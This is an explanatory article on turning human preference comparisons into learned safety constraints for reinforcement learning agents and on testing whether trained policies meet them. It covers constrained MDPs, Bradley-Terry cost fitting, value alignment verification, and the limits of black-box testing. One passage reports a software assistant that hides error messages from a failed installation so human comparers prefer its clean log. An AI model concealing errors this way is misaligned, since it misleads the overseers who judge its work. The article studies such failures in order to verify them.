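# Verifying that learned policies satisfy constraints derived from human preferences

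## How human comparisons become a constraint that a policy can be checked against

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for how well things go, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Engineers use this method for robots, self-driving cars and fine-tuning language models. They usually also want to limit how the agent earns its reward, but many of those limits are hard to put into a formula. For example, people can recognise a car that changes lanes aggressively without being able to define aggression. Researchers therefore show people pairs of behaviours, ask which one is safer, and fit a numerical limit to the answers. Someone then has to check that the trained agent stays within this limit, which is itself an estimate.

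A robot that carries parcels along city pavements should arrive quickly without passing too close to people. How close is too close probably depends on the robot's speed, the width of the pavement, whether the person has noticed the robot, and whether that person is a child. Nobody knows the full rule, but most pedestrians would recognise a bad pass if they saw it.

### The constrained decision problem

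A state describes the situation at one moment: where the robot is, how fast it is moving, where the people around it are. An action is what the robot does next, such as slowing down or steering left. A policy, written π, is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. Run the policy from the depot to somebody's front door and the sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, written τ. Each step earns a reward r, and the discounted return adds the rewards up:

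r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. Streets are unpredictable, so the same policy produces different trajectories on different days. Training therefore aims to maximize the expected return R(π), the average return over all trajectories the policy might produce, weighted by their probability.

A designer could try to put safety into the reward, by subtracting something for every close pass. The difficulty is how much to subtract. With too small a penalty the robot buys speed with close passes, and with too large a penalty it never leaves the depot. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, keep the two apart: the reward covers the task, which is easy to define (time to the destination, say), and a separate cost function c covers safety. The standard form of this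 idea is the constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to Eitan Altman's work of 1999:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here C(π) is the expected discounted total cost, computed like the expected return but with c in place of r, and d is the threshold. A policy is feasible if C(π) ≤ d. Suppose c is 1 for every second the robot spends within a metre of somebody, and d is 0.5. Then a feasible policy averages at most half a second per trip within that distance.

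With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and one step per second, a close pass five minutes into the trip counts for about 5% as much as the same pass at the start, even though the timing matters little to the person being passed. For a trip with a definite end, one can set γ to 1, and the calculations below use that value.

The word "expected" matters even more. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 trips, keeping its distance throughout 990 of them and trailing somebody at arm's length for 40 seconds on each of the other ten. The average is 0.4 seconds per trip, so the policy is feasible, even though the ten people it trailed would find its behavior unacceptable.

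The constraint can be written more strictly. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven formulations, which differ mainly in how many violations they allow. One caps the probability that a trip contains any violation, which is 1% for the robot above. Another requires, with probability 1, that every trip stay within the budget. The strictest limit the cost at every step, again with probability 1, so one close pass in the robot's lifetime breaks the constraint. The probability that a trip contains at least one unsafe second can never exceed the expected number of unsafe seconds per trip, so a designer who wants violations on at most 1% of trips can cap that expected number at 0.01. This cap is sufficient, but often stricter than necessary.

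Whether a limit should apply at every step or on average depends on the harm. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a motor whose torque limit must hold at every step, because exceeding it once can wreck the hardware. For the delivery robot, "never hit anyone" looks like a rule for every step, while "don't crowd people" might reasonably be a limit on the average. The choice also depends on whether a policy can be trained to meet the limit. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for language models, first formulates a cost limit on every response to every prompt. It then replaces this with a limit on the average cost, plus an adjustable safety margin, because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee the strict version.

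### From answers to a cost function

So far c has been a given. To learn it, researchers put preference queries to people: here are two trips down the same street, which one is safer? The usual model of the answers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and treats each answer as a noisy reading of an underlying score. In the version for costs that Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, use, the probability that a person prefers trip A to trip B is

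P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(C(B) − C(A)))

where C(A) and C(B) are the total costs of the two trips. Say the robot crowds somebody for one second on trip A and for three seconds on trip B, and say that a second of crowding counts as one unit of cost. The difference is 2, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−2), or about 0.88. Roughly one person in eight would pick the worse trip, through inattention or because something else about it appealed to them. If the costs were equal the probability would be one half.

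Fitting uses people's answers to estimate the costs. The cost model, usually a neural network, takes a state and an action and returns a number. Adding those numbers along a trajectory gives an estimated total cost, and the formula turns two totals into a probability for the answer the person gave. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the current cost model assigns 0.88 to the answer, the loss is 0.13; if the person had given the other answer, the loss would have been 2.13. The training algorithm adjusts the network over thousands of answers to reduce the average loss. The answers don't identify which second of a trip was bad, so the algorithm has to infer that from patterns across many trips. Chirra and colleagues point out that this inference gets harder as the stretches of behaviour get longer.

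### Why comparisons need a threshold from elsewhere

If trip A costs 1 and trip B costs 3, adding 10 to both costs leaves the difference at 2 and the probability that a person prefers A at 0.88. But with a threshold of 2, trip A is acceptable under the original costs and neither trip is acceptable under the new ones. More comparisons cannot determine which costs are right, because each comparison depends only on the difference between two costs.

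*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) states that even exact knowledge of every choice probability would determine the scores of whole trajectories only up to an added constant. This rarely matters in ordinary reinforcement learning, because adding the same amount to every trajectory's score doesn't change which policy is best. It can matter when trajectories vary in length, because a constant added at every step then favours longer or shorter ones, and comparisons between segments of equal length can't reveal it (*Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, 2022). For a constraint, the constant matters even when lengths are equal, because it can change whether a total lies above or below the threshold d.

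In practice, comparisons often reveal even less than cost differences. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) includes the case of a person who never errs and always picks the lower-cost trip. Their choices reveal the order of the trips but not the size of the gaps between them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people err more often when two options are close, so the error rate measures the distance between them. This works only with unlimited data, the same pairs shown to people repeatedly, and errors that follow the model exactly. Real datasets mostly contain each pair once or a few times, so it seems safest to treat them as giving only an order.

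*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) illustrates how comparisons omit how much better one behaviour is than another. Its example has three routes across a small grid: one good, one bad and one slightly worse than bad. Comparing them in pairs treats "good beats bad" the same as "bad beats slightly worse", although the first gap is larger. The paper's method has the person sort behaviours into groups and state how large the gaps between groups are. This recovers some of the missing information, but it still doesn't establish where acceptable behaviour ends.

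The simplest way to locate the limit on the learned cost scale is to also ask people whether each trip was acceptable. Li and colleagues add these answers to the same model by imagining a trip that lies exactly on the limit. Its true cost is d, and its learned cost is set to 0 by convention. Calling a trip safe then amounts to preferring it to the imaginary one. If the trip's learned cost is Ĉ(τ), the probability of a "safe" label is 1 / (1 + e^Ĉ(τ)), which is 73% for a learned cost of −1 and 27% for a learned cost of +1. Dai and colleagues use the same method for text, with an imaginary borderline response that has cost zero. Their annotators call a response safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. Chirra and colleagues instead assume that the designer already knows d, and they collect only safe or unsafe labels on segments of behaviour, without comparisons.

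*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticizes mixing comparisons with labels. When both responses in a pair are harmless, the comparison still pushes the cost of one up relative to the other. Comparisons also multiply faster than labels. Nine responses to a prompt yield nine labels but 36 pairs, so the pairs can outweigh the labels and lift a harmless response above zero. The comparison part of the loss doesn't prevent this, although both costs can shift and still stay negative. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* instead trains a cost model directly on labelled examples. But labels alone don't record degrees of harm, so a robot that brushes a sleeve and a robot that knocks somebody over both get "unsafe".

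Even good labels leave a gap, because they mark which individual trips are acceptable, while an expected-cost constraint limits the average cost across trips. If learned costs can be negative, nine very considerate trips at −1 offset a dreadful one at +9, and the average of zero satisfies the constraint. Annotators can seldom judge from single clips how many bad trips people would tolerate, or how bad those trips could be.

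### Three objects and two links

The true constraint is the limit that people have in mind, which nobody observes directly. The learned constraint is the fitted cost model together with its threshold. The company that runs the robots wants to know whether the trained policy respects the true constraint, but it can only check this through the learned one. It needs the policy to meet the learned constraint and the learned constraint to match what people meant, and either condition can fail while the other holds.

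Suppose the cost model captures people's views very well, but the robot cuts a kind of blind corner that was rare in training. Then the policy fails to meet the learned constraint, and more testing of the policy has a fair chance of exposing the failure. Now suppose the annotators saw only clips of adults walking in daylight, and the cost model assigns almost no cost to squeezing past a wheelchair. The policy can meet the learned constraint on every trip while people complain. Testing against the cost model will never reveal this problem, because the fault is in the cost model. The fitted costs may also be systematically biased, for instance too low on average when a few trips go very badly.

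The learned constraint also depends on what annotators can see. Lang and colleagues describe a software assistant that hides the error messages from a failed installation. The person comparing two runs sees a clean log and prefers it, so training favours hiding errors. Similarly, the robot might clip a pedestrian with a rear wheel, outside the front camera's frame. If annotators watched only that camera's footage, their comparisons would train the cost model to treat such trips as acceptable.

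Software engineers make much the same distinction between verification (does the product meet its specification?) and validation (is it the right specification?). The distinction is worth keeping here because people can easily mistake a convincing answer to one question for an answer to both.

### Checking the finished policy

Training a policy under a constraint does not verify that the policy satisfies it. A common training method has the agent maximise reward minus λ times cost. After each round, the algorithm compares the average cost with the threshold d, then raises λ if the cost is too high and lowers it if there is slack. Under ideal conditions this settles on the best feasible policy, but real training stops at some point, perhaps with the cost still a little above d. The cost figures also come from the trajectories that shaped the policy, and optimisation tends to push a policy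 towards behaviour whose cost the model underestimates. Verification therefore starts once the policy is frozen and preferably uses evidence that played no part in training, as held-out safety tests for language models do. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a driving test, where the examiner does not need to know how the candidate learned and would like to ask as few questions as possible.

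A preference query goes to a person ("which of these two trips is safer?"), while a test query goes to the policy. For example, a tester might put the robot in front of a doorway, have someone step out two metres ahead, and record what the robot does. Test queries take computer time in a simulator and somewhat more resources on a real street, whereas preference queries take human attention. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, describes human verdicts as the closest available to the intended task, but also as sparse and expensive. A learned cost model can judge every step of every trip at almost no expense, but its verdicts are only as good as its ability to generalise beyond the data that people labelled.

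How much a tester can find out also depends on access. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes black-box access, where the tester supplies inputs and observes outputs, from white-box access, where the tester can also inspect the network's weights and intermediate computations. A tester with black-box access can watch the robot in staged encounters, but needs white-box access to calculate from the weights what the robot could do across a whole range of encounters. "Outside-the-box" access covers documentation, training data and the developer's own evaluation results. It is important for learned constraints because the policy's weights don't record what the annotators saw or what instructions they had, and without that information an outsider can hardly judge whether the learned constraint is the one people meant. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026),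 outside evaluators of the most advanced AI systems often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion.

A check can produce a false pass, which certifies a policy that violates the constraint, or a false fail, which rejects a policy that satisfies it. Terminology varies between papers. Brown and colleagues call a false pass a false positive, while Li and colleagues call it a Type II error, which in ordinary statistics is a false negative. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. In the labelling scheme of Chirra and colleagues, for example, one unsafe moment makes a whole segment unsafe, so harmless moments next to a violation can also be labelled unsafe. A cost model fitted to such labels will tend to overstate cost, which means fewer false passes and more false fails. That is probably the right tradeoff for a robot among pedestrians, though a company whose good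 policies keep failing will be tempted to loosen the test. Even a test with no false passes against the learned constraint may have many against the true one.

How much a passed check shows depends on the method used. A proof covers every case in a stated set. For example, it can show that the policy never drives forward for any pedestrian position in a given region and any sensor error up to a given size. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls this a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", and for a moving robot those assumptions normally include a model of how pedestrians behave. A statistical bound is based on sampled trips and has the form "with 95% confidence, the expected cost is below 0.5". It holds if the sampled trips resemble the real ones, but the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) warns that they may not. Even when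 they do, the bound can miss rare events. A passed test with no statistical argument behind it shows only that the policy behaved acceptably in the cases tested. A failed test can be conclusive, because one reproducible case of the robot passing close to a pedestrian refutes any claim that it never does so. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a general framework that defines safety guarantees relative to a model of the world and a safety specification. If that specification is a learned constraint, even a flawless proof doesn't show that the constraint matches what people meant.

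## A short test that any agent can take

Brown and colleagues were the first to formalise the idea of a driving test for agents. The tester has to decide whether an agent's behaviour suits a particular human. The tester writes the questions before seeing any agent, so the same test has to work for every agent.

Their setting has no separate cost. Everything the human cares about sits in one reward, where a large negative weight on something dangerous does the work of a cost, and the limit applies to how much of that reward the agent may lose. Let V*(s) be the highest expected return, by the human's reward, that any policy can achieve from state s. Let V^π(s) be the return that the policy under test achieves from the same state. The policy is ε-aligned if

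V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s

This condition has to hold from every starting point, not just on average, so a delivery robot that does well from 999 doorsteps and badly from one is not ε-aligned. Setting ε to zero gives exact alignment, which allows only actions that are best by the human's reward. Exact alignment also avoids part of the threshold problem, because doubling all the human's weights doesn't change which actions are best. But if ε is 0.5, the tester has to know what half a unit of reward means to the human.

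The smallest-test problem is then to choose a set T of test queries, with as few queries as possible, such that

P(π passes T) ≤ δ_fpr for every policy π that is not ε-aligned

P(π fails T) ≤ δ_fnr for every policy π that is ε-aligned

The first line limits false passes and the second limits false fails. Both are necessary, since a test that fails every agent never produces a false pass. In the exact version of the problem, the tester also knows the human's reward weights. This assumption removes the question of whether the learned constraint is the one people meant, but the question returns when the human can only give preferences.

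### From a reward to a list of inequalities

The exact tests rest on a reward that is a weighted sum of features:

R(s) = w · φ(s)

Here φ(s) lists measured properties of the state and w lists the weight the human gives to each. In a small gridworld with white cells and water cells, φ(s) records which kind of cell the agent is on, and w has two entries, w_white and w_water.

Returns are then weighted sums as well. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s and afterwards follows the human's best policy. Write Φ(s, a) for the expected discounted feature counts, meaning how many white cells and how many water cells it will cross. The expected return is w · Φ(s, a). If a is the best action in s and b is a worse one, then

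w · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

Now treat the weights as unknown. The inequality cuts the space of possible weights along a plane through the origin and keeps one side, called a half-space. There is one such inequality for each state and each suboptimal action. Stack the feature-count differences as the rows of a matrix Δ, and the region where all the inequalities hold is what Brown and colleagues call the aligned reward polytope. An agent with reward weights w' is inside it if

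Δw' > 0

where every entry of the product has to be positive.

Passing this check guarantees good behaviour, and the argument is simplest when the human has a single best action in each state. If Δw' > 0, then any single departure from the human's best policy lowers the return under the agent's own reward. A standard result in reinforcement learning says that a policy which no single departure can improve is optimal. The human's best policy is therefore also optimal for the agent, and every other action is strictly worse. A rational agent, which always takes an action with the highest return under its own reward, will then do what the human would want in every state. Conversely, any rational agent that does what the human would want in every state passes the check, so there are no false positives or false negatives. Ties complicate the argument, because the agent may prefer one of two actions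 that the human considers equally good.

### Two paths around the water

Suppose path A crosses four white cells and path B crosses one white cell and one water cell, both ending at the same goal. With no discounting, the feature counts are (4, 0) and (1, 1), so the difference is (3, −1). A human who prefers A contributes the row

3w_white − w_water > 0

An agent with weights (−1, −10) gets −3 + 10 = 7 and passes. An agent with weights (−1, −2) gets −3 + 2 = −1 and fails because its penalty for water is too small to justify walking three extra cells to avoid the water.

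One row isn't enough to catch every bad agent. An agent with weights (1, −10) scores 13 on this row and passes, yet it earns reward for each white cell it enters and would rather wander than reach the goal. A second comparison, between a route of five white cells and a route of six, adds the row −w_white > 0, which this agent fails.

The inequalities have to be strict. Checking only that Δw' ≥ 0 establishes that the human's best policy is optimal under the agent's reward, so the agent could behave well, but other policies may be optimal too. An agent whose weights are all zero passes this check on any map, yet it regards every policy as optimal, including one that walks straight into the water. The weights (−1, −3) also pass, but they make paths A and B exactly equal, so the agent might take either. Alignment requires that every policy the agent might regard as optimal is acceptable to the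 human, and the strict inequality adds that requirement.

A map with 100 cells and four actions can produce up to 300 rows, but most are usually unnecessary. If an agent dislikes white cells and would walk three extra ones to avoid the water, it would also walk two. The row (2, −1) is the sum of (3, −1) and (−1, 0), so it must pass whenever they do. Linear programming, a method for optimising a weighted sum under linear inequalities, finds such rows automatically. The tester sets aside one row at a time and computes the lowest value its product with the weights can take while the products for all the other remaining rows stay at zero or above. If that value is zero or more, the row is redundant, and the tester can delete it without changing the test's verdicts.

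### What the tester can ask for

A direct check of Δw' > 0 requires the agent's reward weights. Brown and colleagues show that weaker kinds of access also allow an exact test if the agent is rational and its reward is linear in the same features as the human's. In the table, k is the number of features.

| What the agent reveals | Test queries | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Its reward weights | 1 | Exact |
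| Its reward in chosen states | k | Exact |
| Its values for chosen states and actions | About 2k if actions have certain outcomes | Exact |
| Which of two trajectories it prefers | One per remaining row of Δ | Exact if the trajectories reproduce the rows |
| Which action it takes in chosen states | Depends on the heuristic | False passes possible |

The tester computes the weights from the rewards with ordinary algebra. In the gridworld, the tester asks for the reward on one white cell and one water cell, and these give both weights directly. When features overlap, the tester picks k states whose feature lists are linearly independent and solves k equations.

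Recovering the reward from an agent's values takes one more step. The value of taking action a in state s is the reward in s plus the discounted value of the next state. If the agent reports both values, the tester can subtract the discounted value of the next state from the value of the action to get the reward. When an action can lead to several states, the tester needs the value of each, so the number of queries grows.

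For trajectory preferences, the tester shows the agent paths A and B and asks which it would rather take. "No preference" counts as a failure, for the same reason that the inequality is strict. When outcomes are random, a row of Δ compares average feature counts, and a single pair of trajectories may not match those averages.

A policy network trained end to end may not provide these forms of access. It maps observations to actions and may contain no reward, and any preferences it outputs between trajectories might not match its actions. A tester can nearly always observe those actions, so the last row of the table probably matters most in practice.

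### When only actions are visible

Brown and colleagues study three heuristics for choosing the states in which to watch the agent act. With each one, the agent fails if it takes an action that the human considers suboptimal. An exactly aligned agent never takes such an action, so every error is a false pass.

The critical-state heuristic, which comes from earlier work on when people should trust a robot, picks states where the value of the best action exceeds the average value of all actions by more than a threshold. These are meant to be the states where the choice of action matters a lot. This seems a sensible use of limited questions, but the average can hide a disastrous action. If three actions are worth 0 and a fourth is worth −8, the average is −2 and the difference is only 2, so a threshold of 3 would leave that state out of the test. The heuristic can also miss small errors that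 add up. An agent that loses 0.1 at each of 100 steps has lost 10 by the end, perhaps without passing through a single critical state.

A second heuristic borrows from machine teaching, which looks for the smallest set of examples that would teach a learner the human's reward. The tester finds a few trajectories that are enough to teach the reward, then checks the agent's action in each state along them. This covers the relevant trade-offs better than searching for high-stakes states, but it uses a query on every state in a trajectory, including uninformative ones.

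The third test starts from the reduced matrix Δ and, for each remaining row, queries the agent in a state that produced it. This keeps the test short, but an action contains less information than the row it stands for. A first step to the left may begin path A or another route that turns into the water three cells later. A single action also doesn't show whether the agent preferred it or broke a tie. The agent with all-zero weights can pass any of the three tests by luck.

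Choosing the test states more cleverly cannot remove the errors, because Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of sampled actions can verify a black-box policy exactly. Suppose a policy always acts optimally and so passes a test that samples n actions. If it is changed to take a harmful action with a small probability p in one state, it is no longer exactly aligned. Yet even if all n samples come from that state, the changed policy matches the original on every sample with probability (1 − p)^n, which is above zero for any finite n and approaches one as p shrinks. With p at one in a thousand and n at 500, the changed policy passes about 61% of the time, and the tester would need roughly 3,000 samples from that one state to reduce this to 5%.

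Even when a policy is deterministic and the map is finite, an exact check has to visit every state, because a policy with no assumed structure can be right in 9,999 states and wrong in the last one. Such a check is impossible with infinitely many states. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports that, similarly, finite observations of a neural network cannot in general certify even simple properties over an open-ended range of inputs. It also notes that such results don't rule out verifying restricted systems.

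The exact tests rely on the assumption that the agent is rational. If the agent always maximises a weighted sum of two features, its answer about one path gives information about its weights, which determine what it does everywhere else. Without this assumption, an answer about one state gives no information about other states.

A tester who accepts an approximate result doesn't need to assume that the agent is rational, but has to run many trials. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes what people want as a large population of separate requirements, each with its own measure of failure, range of situations and acceptable level. For the delivery robot, one requirement might be that it blocks wheelchair users in at most 2% of encounters on narrow pavements. The tester draws requirements at random, tries the policy on fresh examples of each, and accepts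 it only if it meets all of them. Suppose the tester wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a policy that misses more than 5% of requirements by more than 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. By the paper's theorem, 120 requirements with 35 examples each are enough, or 4,200 trials in all.

The policy can be any program, regardless of its features or reasoning. But the test takes 4,200 trials, far more than the two questions about water. The guarantee also controls only false passes, so a policy exactly at the acceptable level on some requirement can fail through sampling noise. And it applies only to the population of requirements that somebody wrote down, which may leave out what people care about.

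### One map or every map

So far, alignment has meant alignment on one map. Suppose a human has weights (−1, −10) and an agent has weights (−1, −4). On the map with paths A and B, the agent gets −3 + 4 = 1 and passes. On another map, the dry route is five cells longer than the wet one. The human would still go round, because five extra cells reduce the human's reward by 5 and the water reduces it by 10. The agent goes through the water and, by the human's reward, loses 5 units. The test was correct for the first map, but that map had no detour long enough to distinguish a weight of −4 from a weight of −10.

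More questions on the first map wouldn't help. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point for the reverse problem of teaching an agent a reward. If a second environment allows feature-count differences in directions that the first does not, some wrong reward fits all possible feedback in the first environment but fails in the second. The group, which includes Brown, calls the 2021 problem "machine testing", the counterpart of machine teaching.

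Their experiments suggest that a few well-chosen environments can close most of the gap. They generated 50 gridworlds with the same reward but different layouts and held out ten. Their algorithm first picks environments that expose different trade-offs, then picks the feedback within them. It used four to seven gridworlds on average, depending on the type of feedback, and the resulting rewards led to no loss on the ten held-out maps. Feedback spread at random, with the same budget, left substantial losses. In a second set of worlds with lava, random comparisons did particularly badly because two random trajectories rarely differ in whether they touch lava. A tester who draws questions at random would probably waste most of them in the same way. However, the algorithm needs a teacher who already knows the true reward, and good performance on the held-out maps depends on their resembling the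 others.

Brown and colleagues prove that two specially built environments are enough to verify a rational agent across the infinite family of environments with the same states and reward, whatever their walls, moves and discount factors. The idea comes from *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), in which Amin and Singh wanted to discover an agent's unknown reward by experiment.

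In Amin and Singh's setup, the experimenter can change how the agent's actions move it between states. In the first stage, the experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent choose in each one whether to stay there forever or switch to the partner. The choice shows which of the two the agent finds more rewarding, and a knockout tournament among 64 states finds the best one in six rounds. A similar tournament finds the worst. In the second stage, each remaining state offers a choice between staying put and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the agent takes the gamble at α = 0.3 and refuses it at α = 0.4, its reward for that state lies between 60% and 70% of the way from worst to best. The experimenter repeats this with smaller and smaller steps in α, for all states at once. For d states and a precision of ε, the number of environments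 needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε.

A tester who knows the human's reward already knows which states should come out best and worst, and at what odds the human would be indifferent to each gamble, so there is no need to search for them. Roughly speaking, the tester can check the two extremes in one environment and the gambles in between in another, which takes two experiments instead of a logarithmic number.

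A test with only two environments requires a very powerful tester. The tester must be able to build any transition between any states, so that a step in one corner of a maze can land the agent in the opposite corner. The tester must also see the agent's whole policy in each environment, which for a million states means a million actions. The agent, in turn, has to work out an optimal policy for an environment unlike any it has met. Amin and Singh themselves call it unrealistic to assume that an experimenter can arbitrarily influence an agent's environment.

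They also studied an experimenter who can only put up walls in a ten-by-ten maze. Observing an agent in a single maze left large errors, and with rewards from 0 to 10, even the best of 1,300 single-maze set-ups misjudged at least one cell by more than 5 on average. They propose a greedy rule for choosing further mazes, which picks at each step the maze that should rule out the most candidate rewards. This rule needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy. A test built from ordinary mazes seems much more practical for a robotics company, though it would lose the guarantee over all environments.

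An agent with the same reward in every state is indifferent between all policies, so it may happen to behave exactly like a well-aligned agent in each experiment. Amin and Singh point out that even an all-powerful experimenter cannot rule this out with any number of experiments. They set the case aside because experimenters usually study agents with goals. That exclusion is harder to accept in a safety test, since the same agent can do anything after the test. The two-environment test seems to have the same gap unless the agent reports every action it regards as optimal, not just the one it takes.

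### The driving experiment

Drivers can't write down reward weights for driving, so Brown and colleagues also tried to build a test from preferences alone, in a simulated driving task with continuous positions and speeds. The tester shows the human pairs of short driving clips, and each answer gives one inequality on the weights, just as the choice between paths A and B did. The questions left after filtering become the test, and an agent passes if its preferences agree with the human's on all of them.

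Because the answers are noisy, Brown and colleagues begin the filtering by estimating which weights are plausible given all of them. They then discard answers that look like mistakes in light of the others. They also discard questions where the two clips probably differ by less than ε in value, so that an agent doesn't fail over a negligible difference. Finally, they use linear programming to remove redundant questions, as in the gridworld.

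The method worked well with simulated humans, whose true weights the experimenters know. Accuracy rose with the number of preferences but gained little beyond 50. In one case the filters cut 100 questions down to six, and the six-question test sorted every candidate agent correctly. That is encouraging, but the simulation removes several difficulties. The simulated human's reward is linear in the same features that the test uses, and each candidate agent is also a set of weights on those features. Only the human's weights are unknown, and a few dozen comparisons can narrow them down when there are few features.

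The pilot with real preferences went less well. The authors answered the questions themselves, and the accuracy of the resulting tests peaked at 72%. They had no true weights to compare with, so they set the ground truth by looking at how candidate agents drove and deciding which ones were acceptable.

This makes the 72% hard to interpret. A test that fails every agent is right about all the misaligned ones, so the figure has to be compared with the mix of agents in the pool. Some of the errors may also come from the judging, since people reviewing driving can miss a fault or change their standards partway through. The judges had also supplied the preferences and designed the method, and other drivers might have given different preferences and different judgments. Still, the drop from the simulated results is what one would expect if human preferences about driving don't fit a weighted sum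 of a few features, though the pilot was too small to show whether this is the cause.

Later work on physical robots has mostly used other checks. Karnan (2024) describes the driver's test in his dissertation, *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences*, and notes that sampling a policy in every state is often impossible for a task like driving. He verifies his own robots in three other ways. For a robot that imitates a human's route, he measures the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap between a point on one path and the nearest point on the other. For robots that should prefer some terrains to others, he counts a run as successful if it reaches the goal and respects the operator's ranking of terrains. For robots that move among people, he had participants fill in questionnaires about how safe and considerate the robot seemed. These checks don't require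 a reward or a rational agent, but they cover only the routes that were tested.

### Does the agent have to be rational?

The exact tests examine an agent's preferences and infer its behavior by assuming that it acts rationally, which real agents do only imperfectly. Suppose a delivery robot has exactly the human's weights, but its planner looks only two seconds ahead and cuts blind corners. The robot would pass a test of its weights, its rewards and its preferences between clips by answering honestly, but the pass would be false because the robot would still run into somebody.

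Brown and colleagues accept that exact verification is for idealised agents, and they offer action-query heuristics and approximate tests for the rest. An action query would catch the robot that cuts corners if the test included a blind corner. But the tester selects states by reasoning about which rewards an agent might have, so the test is designed to find wrong weights and does not favour states where a particular planner fails. The 61% calculation above applies in full to an agent with such a planner.

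*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) suggests that we can't easily relax the assumption by learning how irrational the agent is from its behaviour. When an agent acts optimally, observing it in enough different environments determines its reward, up to harmless changes of scale. But if it may act suboptimally, even observing it in many tasks may not determine its reward, and a wrong guess can lead to an almost arbitrarily large loss. For example, if an agent avoids water, we can't tell from this behaviour alone whether it dislikes water and plans well or likes water and plans perversely.

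That paper is about inferring what humans want, so its argument also applies to the human side of the test. When the human's weights are inferred from preferences, the tester needs a model of how people err, and a wrong model can shift the inequalities. The result may matter less for the agent, since a company that wants its robot to stay out of the water doesn't need to know why it stays out, as long as it will continue to. But the short test was supposed to establish that it will. A tester who can't attribute a reward to the agent has to examine its behaviour state by state, and assume that it acts the same way in use as it does during the test.

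### Do the agent and the human see the same features?

The product Δw' makes sense only if the agent's weights refer to the same features as the human's. Brown and colleagues reply that a reward that is linear in its features can still be complex, because the features can be complicated functions of the state, including the outputs of a neural network. This addresses the objection that real preferences aren't linear in speed and distance, but it deals less well with the requirement that both parties share the features, since two networks trained on different data will generally compute different ones. Five years later, Larian and colleagues still assumed shared linear features.

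*Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein) gives an example of how learning a reward from human behavior can fail. A self-driving car learns from data in which drivers stop for people walking dogs, but the data includes no dogs without people. At least four rewards fit this data: stop for pedestrians, stop for pedestrians who have dogs, stop for pedestrians or dogs, and stop for any object, including a plastic bag. The third is the intended one. A car that learned the second will not stop for a dog on its own.

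If the human's feature list contains "pedestrian" and "dog" but no combination of the two, a preference test assumes that a car that stops for a person with a dog gives weight to one or the other. The proof that a few questions cover all the rest relies on this assumption. The proof fails for this car, which responds only to the combination, so the verdict covers only the pairs of clips that the tester showed it. This can happen even if neither the tester nor the car does anything wrong. A question about a dog alone would expose the fault, but the tester would have to think to ask it.

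Mahmud and colleagues propose asking the agent to explain its reward as well as state it. In their example, the car reports how much each feature contributed when it met a person with two dogs: 0.5 for the combination, 0.25 for the pedestrian, 0.15 for the dogs and 0.1 for objects in general. From the low figure for dogs, the tester can spot a problem with a situation that isn't in the data. The tester only has to notice that the reasons look wrong in a familiar case, without foreseeing the missing one. By their analysis, each time a person ranks a randomly generated pair of explanations, the set of possible rewards halves, so about seven rankings would eliminate 99% of it.

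These figures again assume that the reward is a linear function of the listed features. They also assume that the person can tell a good explanation from a bad one and that the explanation reflects how the agent decides. For a linear reward it does, because the contributions follow directly from the weights. For a neural network, methods of this kind only approximate its behaviour near one input. An explanation can therefore reveal that an agent relies on the wrong feature, but a reassuring one doesn't provide the proof that the short test depended on.

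## Bounding how badly a policy might do when the human's reward is uncertain

The short test needs the human's reward weights, or at least a narrow range of them. After a few dozen comparisons the range can still be wide, and a policy may be acceptable under some weights in it but not others. A Bayesian tester keeps the whole range, gives each candidate reward a probability, and works out how the policy would do under each one. The result is a statement such as "given people's answers, there is a 95% probability that this policy loses no more than 5 units". The policy doesn't have to be rational, because the tester simulates the policy's behaviour instead of inferring it from the policy's preferences.

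The probabilities come from Bayes' rule. For reward weights w,

P(w | answers) ∝ P(answers | w) × P(w)

P(w) is the prior, the probability the tester assigns to w before seeing any answers. P(answers | w) is the likelihood, the probability that a person with weights w would give those answers. For comparisons, it is calculated with the Bradley-Terry model. The left-hand side is the posterior.

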